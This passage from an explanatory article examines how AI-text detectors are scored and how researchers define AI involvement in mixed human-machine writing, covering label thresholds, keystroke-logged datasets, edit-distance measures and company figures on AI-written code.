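# What counts as AI involvement: defining the ground truth for work made by people and machines together

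## Why a detector's accuracy depends on a definition

An AI detector is a program that reports whether an AI system wrote a text. Schools, publishers and scientific conferences now use detectors, the best known of which are Pangram and GPTZero, and people lose out when their work is flagged. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 submissions to its track for position papers (papers that argue for a view), 18.4% of the total, largely because of their Pangram scores. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw describes an email from a prospective client saying that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. She says she wrote all of it herself.

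A detector's accuracy depends on what it is checked against. Researchers call the label they treat as correct the ground truth. This label is easy to assign when a person wrote the whole text alone or a chatbot produced all of it. Mixed work, to which both a person and an AI system contributed, requires a label rule, an explicit rule for which works count as AI. The field has not settled on one.

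In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI models and Pangram 4.1 on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Results on unmixed text were close to perfect. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated documents, and out of 9,687 English documents of trusted human origin, Pangram flagged none and Gemini one. But Desai and colleagues gave Pangram no score on human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, because the datasets and Pangram define AI involvement differently. The datasets label all such texts as AI prose, even in a set where the edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. Scoring it against the datasets' labels would have penalized it on texts where it worked as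 its makers intended.

### What a detector returns, and how to score it

Detectors differ in what they report. The version of Pangram that NeurIPS used splits a document into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words, assigns each window a probability that it contains AI text, flags those above 0.75 and reports the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that every window was flagged, not that AI wrote every word. GPTZero estimates how likely a document is to be human-written, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most likely of the three.

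Scoring a detector's outputs as right or wrong requires deciding which verdicts count as correct. The research group Epoch AI had three models imitate particular authors' styles and ran the 297 resulting passages through three detectors. One detector, Pangram, missed 10.1% of them if a "Mixed" verdict counts as a miss, and 6.1% if it counts as a detection.

To illustrate the standard scores, suppose a detector flags 2 of 100 essays labeled human and 90 of 100 essays labeled AI.

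- The false positive rate is the share of human-labelled essays that the detector flags, here 2%.
- Recall is the share of AI-labelled essays that it flags, here 90%; the other 10% is the false negative rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged essays that carry the AI label, here 90 out of 92, or about 98%.
- F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, here 0.94.
- AUROC leaves the cutoff aside and measures ranking: it is the chance that a random AI essay gets a higher score than a random human one. If two AI essays score 0.9 and 0.4 and two human essays score 0.6 and 0.1, the AI essay comes out ahead in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A coin toss gets 0.5.
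- The base rate is the share of AI-labelled essays in the whole pile. With 50 of them among 1,000, the same detector catches 45 and wrongly flags 19, and its precision drops to 70%.

A useless detector can get a respectable F1 score. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) report in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that a rule that always answers "AI" gets an F1 of 0.743 on their benchmark of co-written texts, because most of the documents are labeled AI. The rule's AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

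A stricter detector setting usually lowers both the false positive rate and recall, so it makes fewer false accusations but misses more AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) describes the demand for detectors as a demand to keep both kinds of error low. The NeurIPS chairs tested this tradeoff on ten papers that they had ChatGPT generate. All ten scored 100% with Pangram's default windows, but none reached 90% with windows of about 50 words, which localise AI use more finely. The chairs settled on windows of about 100 words, and the share of the same real submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

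### What the evidence is evidence of

Most detectors are classifiers that work from the finished text alone. Pangram is a neural network trained on human and AI writing; GPTZero, by Epoch AI's account, relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) point out in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* that classifiers need no help from the company whose model produced the text. Watermarking does, because the company has to tilt its model's word choices into a statistical pattern that someone who knows the pattern can later test for. Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, call watermarking an active defence and classification passive detection. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, that names the tools which made or changed it. It suits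 images and video better than prose, since anyone who copies the words out of a document leaves the record behind.

Detection methods test for different things. A classifier measures how closely a text resembles known machine writing, a watermark indicates that a particular model produced the words, and metadata records which software handled the file. If a person drafts an essay and has a watermarked model polish it, all three might come back positive, but none would show who wrote the original draft.

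### Where the labels come from

The most common way to get labeled text is to generate it. Russell and colleagues took 30 published articles at a time and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle, so they knew which texts were human and which were AI. Mixed work is harder to label. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) sorts texts into low-AI, high-AI and fully-AI classes according to whether the prompt told the model to rewrite sentence by sentence with minimal edits, rewrite the whole text freely, or continue from a brief opening. This method assumes that the model did roughly what the prompt asked, and that people use AI in practice the way the prompts do. Tolstykh and colleagues rely less on the prompt. For AI texts that human editors had reworked, they used a program to compare each edited version with the original character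 by character and mark what had survived. This measures the edits directly, but it still depends on a rule that surviving characters count as AI and replaced ones as human.

Identifying human writing by its date is easier. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so older writing should be human. Epoch AI collected 495 passages by 99 authors from before 2022. Two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none, and a third, Originality.ai, flagged 19, 16 of which were fiction. *Style as a Confound* (2026) explicitly assumes that documents from before ChatGPT have "negligible AI involvement". This is usually true, but the human baseline in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) consists of web crawls from 2019 to 2021, when some text generated by GPT-2 and GPT-3 was already online. Each such page that a detector correctly flags counts as a false positive. Desai and colleagues excluded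 old web snippets to which someone had later added AI summaries.

The larger limitation is that a date can only label a text "human", so it can reveal false alarms but not the AI text that a detector misses. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged 9 to 15% of recent, unaltered scientific abstracts, but nobody can say how many of those flags were mistakes.

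Logging avoids guesswork by recording who inserted what as the text is written, as Dycke and colleagues did for their benchmark, AITDNA. The method assumes that no text came in by another route, and they discarded texts into which someone had pasted more than 60 characters from outside. Labeling a logged text "human" or "AI" still requires a rule.

Another way to label a text is to ask its writer. Self-report works if writers are honest, remember what happened and mean the same thing by "using AI" as the person asking. Honesty looks doubtful where something is at stake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines a master's program whose applicants sign a statement that they did not use generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of them. Memory is also unreliable. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller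 and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence on each, with or without a chatbot, and were asked a week later to identify the source of each idea and sentence. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of naming the source of an idea correctly were 95% lower when the idea came from the AI and the person had written it up, and 86% lower when the idea was the person's and the AI had helped write it up. Self-report is therefore least reliable for mixed work, which is also the hardest to label by other means.

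The remaining option is human judgement, and some people are very good at it. In Russell and colleagues' study, five annotators who use AI heavily for writing misjudged one of 300 articles when they voted together. Annotators without that experience identified 57% of the AI articles and mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. People in different settings also look for different signs. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,882 "AI-generated" tags on English Wikipedia with surveys of 74 students in Vermont. The students took neutral, unemotional prose as a sign of AI, while the Wikipedia editors took enthusiasm and promotional tone as one. On this account, both groups were often noticing writing that did not fit its setting.

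Some studies use a detector's output as the ground truth. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers could identify AI essays with an AUROC of 0.70, but the study used GPTZero to label which essays were AI, so the figure measures how closely the officers agreed with GPTZero.

### A target without a definition

Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that the field has never consistently defined what it is trying to detect. (LLM stands for large language model.) They compare three published definitions. The first covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". The second covers the output of a pipeline that uses a neural language model. The third requires the content to be cohesive, grammatical and pertinent, which would exclude a model's rambling. A human essay with machine-corrected grammar is AI text under the first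 and broadest definition, but arguably not under the other two.

More fundamentally, they argue that "LLM-generated" describes how a text was produced, while a detector has only the finished words, which could have been produced in more than one way. In practice, they say, detectors target only the kind of text that models return for common, direct prompts. They suspect that the long dispute over whether detection is possible is less technical than it looks, because the two sides assume different amounts of human intervention. For example, they note that a few human edits can badly weaken a watermark, so researchers who expect people to edit the text will judge watermarking differently from those who don't.

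Geng and Poibeau had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine thought, using four prompts, and ran the results through Fast-DetectGPT, an open-source detector. Turing's original got a 33% machine score. The twenty processed versions ranged from 19% to 79%, and ten of them scored lower than the original. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one famous paragraph and one detector, and the paper's broader pessimism about accuracy is harder to justify now, given what Pangram and the newest models achieve on unmixed text. Its complaint about definitions has held up better, since Desai and colleagues, working a year later with far stronger tools, still had to leave a table cell blank.

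### Five texts

Five hypothetical texts make the disagreement concrete.

- Text A: a person wrote it alone.
- Text B: a person wrote it, and AI polished the wording.
- Text C: a person supplied an outline and the claims, AI wrote the prose, and the person checked and approved it.
- Text D: AI drafted it from a one-line request, and a person rewrote most of the sentences.
- Text E: AI wrote it from a one-line request, and someone posted it unread.

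Hardly anyone would dispute that A is human work and E is AI work, but people disagree about B. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten, whereas the demo of *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers, groups AI-polished passages with human ones, and the NeurIPS rules allow light copy-editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* describes abstracts that AI had lightly refined, of which Pangram flagged 64–80% and GPTZero 38–49%. It treats those flags as false positives, which they are only if a refined abstract still counts as human. 张 (2026), in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗*, describes a case from a test by the journal *Nature*. Elena Vicario, who directs research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, had drafted an article without AI, used AI to polish it and then edited it again by hand. Pangram 4 scored it 96% AI. Some people classify texts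 like B by whether a machine touched the sentences, and others by how much it changed them.

With text C, the argument turns to human control. The person decided what to say and takes responsibility for it, but typed almost none of it. The NeurIPS chairs concede that an author could work this way responsibly, verifying every line and using AI only to rephrase the author's own ideas. They still exclude such papers because a reviewer cannot tell them from careless ones. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people short descriptions of hypothetical AI-assisted writing and asked whether the writer ought to disclose the AI's involvement. Two features that text C shares affected the answers. People were more likely to say yes when AI text went into the final version nearly unchanged. When the writer had deliberately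 steered the AI towards a goal, readers were less likely to say yes, but people asked to imagine themselves as the writer were more likely to.

D reverses C: the machine drafts and the person rewrites. Most of the final words are the person's, so a word count favours calling the text human, and a NeurIPS author could plausibly say that humans had "substantially written" it. But the claims and their arrangement may still be the machine's. People disagree about this case because of who wrote first and who controlled the substance. The rewriter might point to the effort involved, but in Fang and colleagues' study the writer's effort had no detectable effect on whether people wanted disclosure. The AI's share may matter more. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that neutral or favourable reactions to disclosed AI help were most common when AI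 had contributed less than half.

Classifiers measure how closely a text resembles machine writing, so they can misjudge even the two easy cases. If McGraw's account is right, her sample was entirely her own work, like text A, but read like machine writing. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author, the three detectors failed to flag 10 to 18% of the passages, though the passages were entirely machine-written.

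## Which words the machine produced

The most literal test of AI involvement is to establish who produced each word of a text. Dycke and colleagues have written the most exact version of this test. They start from the production history, which records what the person and the model each inserted, changed or deleted, and what the person asked for. They use this history to label every token. Tokens are the pieces, usually words or parts of words, in which language models read and write. A token is H if a person produced it, AI if a model did, and MX, for mixed, if it came from both, for example when a model corrected a word that a person had typed. Each AI or MX token is also linked to the prompt behind it.

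Token labels don't yet settle whether an essay counts as AI. For that, Dycke and colleagues compute the AI share of a passage:

$$\text{AI share} = \frac{\text{number of AI tokens in the passage}}{\text{number of all tokens in the passage}}$$

The passage gets the label AI if the share is at least a threshold τ, and the label human otherwise. Mixed tokens count in the denominator but not the numerator, so they lower the share exactly as human tokens do.

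On this account, who produced each word is a matter of fact, but the threshold for counting a text as AI-involved is a policy choice. Two universities could agree on who produced every word of an essay and still label it differently if one forbids AI altogether and the other allows it as long as a person wrote most of the text. To label essays the same way, they would have to agree on the threshold and on the unit, meaning the stretch of text that receives a single label.

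### One paragraph under several rules

Suppose a student hands in this paragraph:

> Our town cut its night buses last year. Ridership had fallen, and the subsidy cost more each winter. I think the council acted too hastily.

The student typed the opening sentence and the words "Ridership had fallen", then asked a model to continue and accepted "and the subsidy cost more each winter". The student then typed "I think the council acted to hasty" and had the model fix the grammar, which changed "to" into "too" and "hasty" into "hastily". If each word counts as one token, the paragraph has 25 tokens: 16 human, 7 AI and 2 mixed. Its AI share is 7/25, or 28%.

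| Unit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Document | τ = 50% | Human |
| Document | τ = 25% | AI |
| Document | τ = 30% | Human, but AI if mixed tokens count as machine-made (36%) |
| Sentence | τ = 50% | Human, AI, human |
| Passages | two boundaries | The seven words the model added are AI |
| Passages | one boundary | Everything after "fallen" is AI, 14 words in all |
| Token | none needed | Seven words are AI |

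In the rows for passages, a boundary is a point where the text switches between human and machine. The rule fixes the number of switches in advance and places them so that the labels differ from the history on as few tokens as possible. With two switches, the labels match the history almost perfectly. With one, the best place is after "fallen", which leaves the student's own opinion about the council labeled AI.

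Rules from other studies would change the table again. *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (2024) has a third label for sentences, "Human-AI Collaborative", which would fit the sentence about ridership and leave the paragraph with no AI sentences. For the dataset in *HACo-Det* (2025), models paraphrased runs of sentences over several rounds. Every paraphrased sentence is labelled as machine text, but the word labels depend on which words the model changed. If that sentence rule covered any revision by a model, the student's complaint about the council would become machine text because of two corrected words.

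### How AITDNA records origin

Dycke and colleagues collected real editing histories by having 99 people write in a text editor that logged every edit. The writers could ask a model to extend the text from a chosen point (a continuation) or rewrite a selected passage (a revision). They could add an instruction, and they accepted or rejected each result. In a session of about 90 minutes, each participant wrote one text alone and then three with a model, aiming for 350 to 450 words each time. The tasks were to argue a position, write something imaginative and explain a topic. In two of the eight sessions, postgraduates did scientific versions of these tasks and wrote peer reviews. The researchers randomly assigned one of five models to each co-written text: Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

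This produced 452 texts. The rule against large outside pastes removed 90 of them. Dycke and colleagues concede that the rule is stricter than necessary, since a log records that someone pasted 80 characters but not whether they came from a chatbot. Of the 362 remaining texts, 95 are entirely human. At a threshold of 50%, about 59% of the whole collection counts as AI, a share inferred from the F1 score of the rule that always answers "AI".

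The histories are real, but the study's design strongly affected how much AI text they contain. The standard instructions gave people ten minutes per text and required them to use the model in three of the four. The editor also had no chat window, which is how most people use these models. AITDNA is therefore good evidence about how human and machine words interleave when people write this way, but poor evidence about how much of an ordinary essay a model writes.

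Dycke and colleagues set it beside five datasets that researchers commonly use to train or test detectors. The figures are averages per text.

| Dataset | How the mixed texts came about | AI tokens | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITDNA | People wrote with one of five models | 50.9% | 23.3 |
| CoAuthor | People wrote with suggestions from GPT-3 | 24.1% | 20.3 |
| SenDetEx | Researchers inserted AI sentences into human texts | 31.0% | 13.6 |
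| BD | Researchers joined long human and AI passages | 65.7% | 2.8 |
| MixSet | A model polished or rewrote human texts | 64.6% | 31.5 |
| DetectRL (polished texts) | A model polished human texts | 63.7% | 50.3 |

BD is the easiest to criticize because it has fewer than three boundaries per text. That fits only a person and a model taking long turns, but the writers in AITDNA switched about once every twenty words. Even the five boundaries that Dycke and colleagues allow in their tests of passage-level labels are far too few to represent such frequent switching.

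The high counts for MixSet and DetectRL are misleading in a different way. MixSet has no log, so Dycke and colleagues reconstructed its histories by aligning each original with the model's version and marking the differences. The model had generated the whole rewritten text at once, but the reconstruction credited any words that matched the original to the human. MixSet's 31 boundaries therefore reflect how patchy the edits were, and the human and the model did not take turns writing. The same is presumably true of DetectRL's 50.

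MixSet and DetectRL label all of these texts AI, but the reconstruction also showed that some contain no AI tokens, presumably because the model returned the text unchanged or only deleted words. Dycke and colleagues describe the threshold in these datasets as effectively 0%. Taken literally, that threshold would make every text AI, including one that no model ever processed, because an AI share is always at least zero. The label actually records that somebody gave the text to a model. That is a usable definition, but it differs from "a machine produced these words", so a detector that correctly finds no machine words in such a text is scored as wrong.

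The choice of threshold matters just as much. In BD, MixSet and DetectRL, roughly two thirds of the documents have an AI share above 50%, while in CoAuthor and SenDetEx fewer than a third do. Under a 50% threshold, most documents in the first three datasets count as AI and most in the other two count as human, and detector scores change with the threshold.

CoAuthor is the most similar to AITDNA, since it also logged real people writing, with 63 writers and 1,445 texts. Its AI share is less than half of AITDNA's, but it has almost as many boundaries. Its tool only offered short continuations, and writers couldn't ask for a revision. A log records what people did with the tool they had, so even a dataset that starts from no particular definition takes on some assumptions from its software.

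### Cases that strain the definition

Text A has an AI share of 0% and text E has 100%. Text C, where the person supplied the claims and AI wrote the prose, is near 100%, and text D is below 50% if the person rewrote most of the words. With τ at 50%, C is AI and D is human. The share for text B, the human draft that AI polished, depends on how we count the words the model substituted. If they count as AI, a heavy polish could push B past 50%. If they count as mixed, because they correct something a person had written, B's share is 0% however thorough the polish was.

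Translation is the extreme version of this problem. Suppose someone writes an essay in Polish and has a model translate it into English. The model produced every English word, so the AI share might be 100%. But each sentence translates one that a person wrote, and if that makes the tokens mixed, the share is 0%. Dycke and colleagues illustrate mixed tokens with corrections, which keep some of the human's wording. Before applying any threshold, someone has to judge whether the idea also covers a text that keeps none of the original words. Dycke and colleagues' division between factual history and normative threshold is useful, but this makes it less clean than they present it.

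If the person behind text E retypes the chatbot's answer instead of pasting it, a keystroke log shows only human typing. The words still correctly count as machine-produced under the definition, but the record is wrong. AITDNA's filter for outside pastes would miss them too, because nobody pasted anything.

A model can also produce words that a person wrote first. Dycke and colleagues point out that language models sometimes reproduce sentences from their training data, or stock phrases that thousands of people have used. Under a rule based on origin, such a sentence counts as AI, but it would count as human if the student had copied it from a book, even though the student and the model would have contributed equally little. Rules that compare a text with a reference body of human writing avoid this, since they give the sentence the same label either way. In text C, the model may likewise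 get credit for repeating a phrase from the person's own outline.

#### Repeated paraphrase

*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) examines text that a model paraphrases repeatedly. The title refers to an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced all its planks, one at a time. One answer is that it is, because its design and purpose survive. By that reasoning, the original writer is still the author of a paraphrase. But if the planks make the ship, authorship passes to whoever supplied the new words. Labeling text by the origin of its tokens follows this second answer.

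Tripto and colleagues collected texts by people and by six language models from seven sources, such as news articles, scientific abstracts and Reddit posts. Four paraphrasing tools, including ChatGPT, then rewrote each text three times in succession. Classifiers had to identify each text's author from seven options, with all the humans counted as one author, and the researchers scored the answers against two keys. After a paraphrase, the "traditional" key still counts the original author as correct, while the "alternative" key counts the paraphrasing tool.

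The best classifier had an average F1 of 0.77 on the original texts. After ChatGPT paraphrased them once, the score fell to 0.33 under the traditional key, a loss of 57.1%. Under the alternative key the average loss was 6.9%. Two further rounds changed little, with the traditional score falling only to 0.29. ChatGPT imposed most of its style in a single pass, rather than gradually as in the puzzle, while the content stayed much the same. A rule that drew the line between human and machine text at the third or fifth paraphrase would therefore put it where very little changes.

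The plainer task of telling human from AI text gave a messier result. On paraphrased news articles, the researchers' own classifier scored 0.83 when paraphrasing left authorship unchanged and 0.60 when it transferred authorship to ChatGPT. On paraphrased answers from a Reddit forum the order reversed, with scores of 0.51 and 0.88. Current detectors are much stronger, but detector strength alone doesn't explain the reversal, since the paraphrased texts were the same under both keys. Tripto and colleagues conclude that the right key depends on the purpose. Where ideas matter most, as in a scientific article, they would leave authorship with the original writer, and for AI detection they would let substantial paraphrasing change it. That seems reasonable, though it leaves "substantial" undefined. They call for a measure of how much authorship survives a paraphrase, with a threshold past which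 the author changes.

#### The word a person was about to type

Autocomplete is the smallest case of mixed authorship and probably the most common. In one example from the data that Dycke and colleagues released, a user types "GPUs are speci" and the model supplies "alized processors". The user had clearly chosen "specialized" already. The machine wrote 16 of the 28 letters, or 57%, so the phrase counts as AI when τ is 50%. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) describes a more lenient rule for the CoAuthor data, which counts a whole word as human if a person typed its first character. Under that rule three of the four words are human, so the AI share is 25% and the phrase no longer counts as AI.

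Neither rule covers the harder case, in which the model suggests the next word before the person has typed any of it and the person accepts a word they already had in mind. No log can record what someone would have typed. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse at Google, where developers working in an IDE, or code editor, often typed what the model would have predicted before its suggestions could appear. By reusing earlier predictions, the team showed suggestions sooner and more often, and developers accepted more of those they saw. The measured share of code written by AI rose by 41% in relative terms. Some of those extra characters must be ones that developers would otherwise have typed themselves.

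### Counting code

Software companies publish AI's share of their output more often than anyone else, and their figures depend on the same choices of unit and denominator. Google's definition is unusually explicit. Tabachnyk and colleagues divide the number of characters developers accepted from AI suggestions by the total number accepted, typed by hand or pasted, excluding pastes of whole files or of at least 1,000 characters. This share was 28.7% over four weeks in March 2025. Excluding all pastes from the denominator raises it to 70.6% for the same period.

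The two figures imply that out of every 100 characters, about 29 came from accepted suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. The measure therefore could not identify the origin of most of the code. A pasted block might be the developer's own work from another file, a colleague's, or a chatbot's. The 28.7% figure counts all pasted code as not AI, and the 70.6% figure leaves it out. AITDNA had the same problem and discarded the affected texts, which a company can't do with its codebase.

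Figures from different years are easy to misread for this reason. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported a 50% share and noted that the denominator excluded pastes. The comparable figure had risen to 70.6% by March 2025, but a reader who compared the 50% with the 28.7% of 2025, which counts pastes, would see a steep decline. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI share of new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). He can hardly have been using the measure that excludes pastes, since 50% in late 2025 is well below 70.6% in March of that year. The same article reports a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.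 "Significantly assisted" includes mixed tokens, for which Google's count of accepted characters has no category.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts lines of code. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code, meaning code that developers have accepted into the shared codebase, at more than 80% as of May 2026. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. According to the footnote, Anthropic's leaders had been giving a figure of 90% or more because their estimate included scripts and experimental code, much of which never gets merged. People did not write all of the remaining lines, under 20%, which include code that other software generated automatically and lines by Claude that the company's tracking missed.

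The gap between the two counts had already caused a dispute. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of code within the company, then qualified this as applying to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average for merged lines nearer 50%, and suggested 90% might be about right if one included every script that someone ran once and discarded. Either count is legitimate, but most people who hear "90% of the code" think of merged code, and AI can easily produce large amounts of code that is never merged. When Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported in November that Claude writes 90% of the company's code, readers could not tell from the percentage alone whether the merged share had risen from 80% or the broader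 count was being used again. Counting work instead of code gives a much lower number. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reports the company's own estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development.

Researchers who study public code often count commits, the batches in which programmers save changes, but AI commits tend to be bigger. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares 41 commits by the coding agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. The median OpenHands commit added 52 lines, and the median human commit added 28. If a project received equal numbers of AI and human commits of those sizes, AI would account for 50% of the commits and 65% of the added lines. The sample is small, and one OpenHands commit in it added 143,802 lines, about as many as 5,000 typical human commits. *Agentic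 Much?* (2026) also finds that the very largest additions are almost twice as frequent among AI-assisted commits as among human ones, and that additions of five lines or fewer are 36% rarer.

Anthropic gives companies that use its coding agent, Claude Code, a dashboard that reports both the share of pull requests containing AI code and the number of AI lines. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for merging, and the dashboard counts one as AI-assisted if Claude Code wrote even one line of it. If ten pull requests had 100 lines each and Claude Code wrote one line in each, the AI share would be 100% by pull request and 1% by line.

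The dashboard's line count also has a threshold, which lowers the machine's share. Software compares the merged lines with what Claude Code wrote in sessions from 21 days before the merge to two days after it. A developer who retyped Claude's code by hand could therefore still see it credited to Claude, unlike the student with the keystroke log. If developers have rewritten the code so that it differs by more than 20% from Claude's version, none of it counts as Claude's. Anthropic says it deliberately chose conservative measures. A passage written by a model and then changed by 30% would count as AI under a 50% threshold like the one in AITDNA, but not on the dashboard.

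## How much the machine changed

Labeling each word works when a person and a model take turns, but it works badly when the model rewrites the person's text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that replaces every word of a human paragraph with a synonym. They argue that no word belongs to only one party, because both contributed to every sentence. They propose measuring how much the model changed the person's draft, which makes AI involvement a quantity between 0 and 1, with text A at 0 and text E at 1.

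### Measuring the distance between two versions

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the edited version. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) divides it by the length of the longer version to get a ratio between 0 and 1.

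Word overlap ignores order. The usual version, Jaccard distance, is

$$1 - \frac{\text{distinct words the two versions share}}{\text{distinct words in either version}}$$

Embedding similarity is meant to compare meaning. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, and 1 minus that cosine gives a distance.

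Suppose a student writes "The council cut the night buses because ridership had fallen" and asks a model to improve it. Here are three possible results, with scores that ignore capitals and punctuation.

| The model's version | Edit distance | Word-overlap distance |
|---|---|---|
| Because ridership had fallen, the council cut the night buses. | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The authority axed late services since passenger numbers had dropped. | 0.80 | 0.88 |
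| The council cut the night buses although ridership had fallen. | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Moving the clause to the front takes four deletions and four insertions in a ten-word sentence, so the edit distance is 0.80, but the words are all the same, so the word-overlap distance is 0. The paraphrase also has an edit distance of 0.80, because it replaces eight of the ten words. Swapping "because" for "although" contradicts the student's explanation, but it is a small change by both measures. The first two edits would probably look minor in a comparison of embeddings, since they keep the meaning. The third might well look minor too, because the sentence is still about the same council, buses and passengers.

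The measures also give very different results for the essay that a model translates from Polish. The two versions share almost no words, so the edit distance is close to 1, but the distance between their embeddings could be near 0 if the embedding model handles both languages.

### Light polish and the detectors

*Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested how detectors respond to different amounts of editing. Saha and Feizi took 300 human texts, 50 each from blogs, emails, news, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches, and had five models polish them. Some prompts asked for a degree of polish, from "extremely minor" to "major", and others for a percentage of words to change, from 1% to 75%. They then dropped versions whose embedding similarity to the original fell below 0.85, which left about 15,000 texts in the dataset, APT-Eval.

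They ran twelve detectors on it. Four were trained classifiers (RADAR and three built on the language model RoBERTa), five relied on word statistics (GLTR, DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT, LLMDet and Binoculars) and three were commercial (ZeroGPT, GPTZero and Pangram). GLTR flagged 7% of the untouched originals and 41% of the texts after GPT-4o gave them an extremely minor polish. When a weaker model, Llama-2-7B, was given the same request, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the polished texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Several detectors hardly distinguished light from heavy editing. The larger RoBERTa classifier flagged 48% of texts with minor polish and 52% with major polish. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the prompt asked for changes to 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it asked for changes to 75%.

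The models changed some of these texts much more than they were told to. Llama-2-7B's "extremely minor" polish has an average edit distance of 0.41, and its "major" polish only 0.51. GPT-4o averaged 0.38 even when told to change 75% of the words. The high flag rates for Llama-2-7B are therefore poor evidence about light editing. GPT-4o's extremely minor polish, at 0.15, is a fairer test.

The detection thresholds were also unusually low. Saha and Feizi chose each one to give the best accuracy on 300 human and 300 AI texts, which meant flagging any text that scored at least 0.01 on Pangram or 0.03 on GPTZero. Few institutions would act on a score of 1%. But Pangram flagged none of the originals at that threshold, so the polishing caused its flags.

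Newer detectors flag less human text and detect more editing. In the study of scientific abstracts that a model had refined, neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any original from 2013–15. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* calls the refined versions light edits, but the prompt asked for a rewrite with at least some changes and did not limit them to grammar. On recent abstracts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered Pangram's flag rate for refined versions only from 85% to 80%, and GPTZero's from 49% to 48%, so most texts must score near one end of the scale. For the 2013–15 papers, Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts and 97% of those a model wrote from scratch using the article. Pangram's flag rate therefore rises with the machine's contribution, but the score for a single abstract does not show how much the model changed.

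Desai and colleagues found that the best general-purpose models labeled the prose as AI in 77–81% of documents where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the text. An answer counts as "AI" only if it puts the AI share at 0.5 or more, but the datasets label even the most lightly edited texts as AI. A model that correctly judged such a text to be 2% AI would therefore be marked wrong.

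GPTZero has added a "Lightly edited by AI" class and says it correctly identifies 65% of AI-polished documents, instead of calling them fully human or fully AI. This improves on a yes-or-no verdict but still misses about a third of them.

### EditLens

EditLens, which Thai and colleagues built largely at the company behind Pangram, estimates how much AI has edited a text. They started with human texts, such as reviews, stories and news, written before language models became widespread. Three models edited these texts under 303 instructions, from fixing grammar to adding detail, and also wrote a fully AI-generated counterpart to each one.

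They then measured the distance between each draft and its edited version in two ways. One was embedding distance. The other, soft n-grams, goes through the phrases of the edited text and asks what share of them have a close match in meaning somewhere in the draft. A rescaling step turns the raw distance $s$ into a target score:

$$\tilde{s} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le \tau_{\text{low}} \\ \dfrac{s-\tau_{\text{low}}}{\tau_{\text{high}}-\tau_{\text{low}}} & \text{in between} \\ 1 & s \ge \tau_{\text{high}} \end{cases}$$

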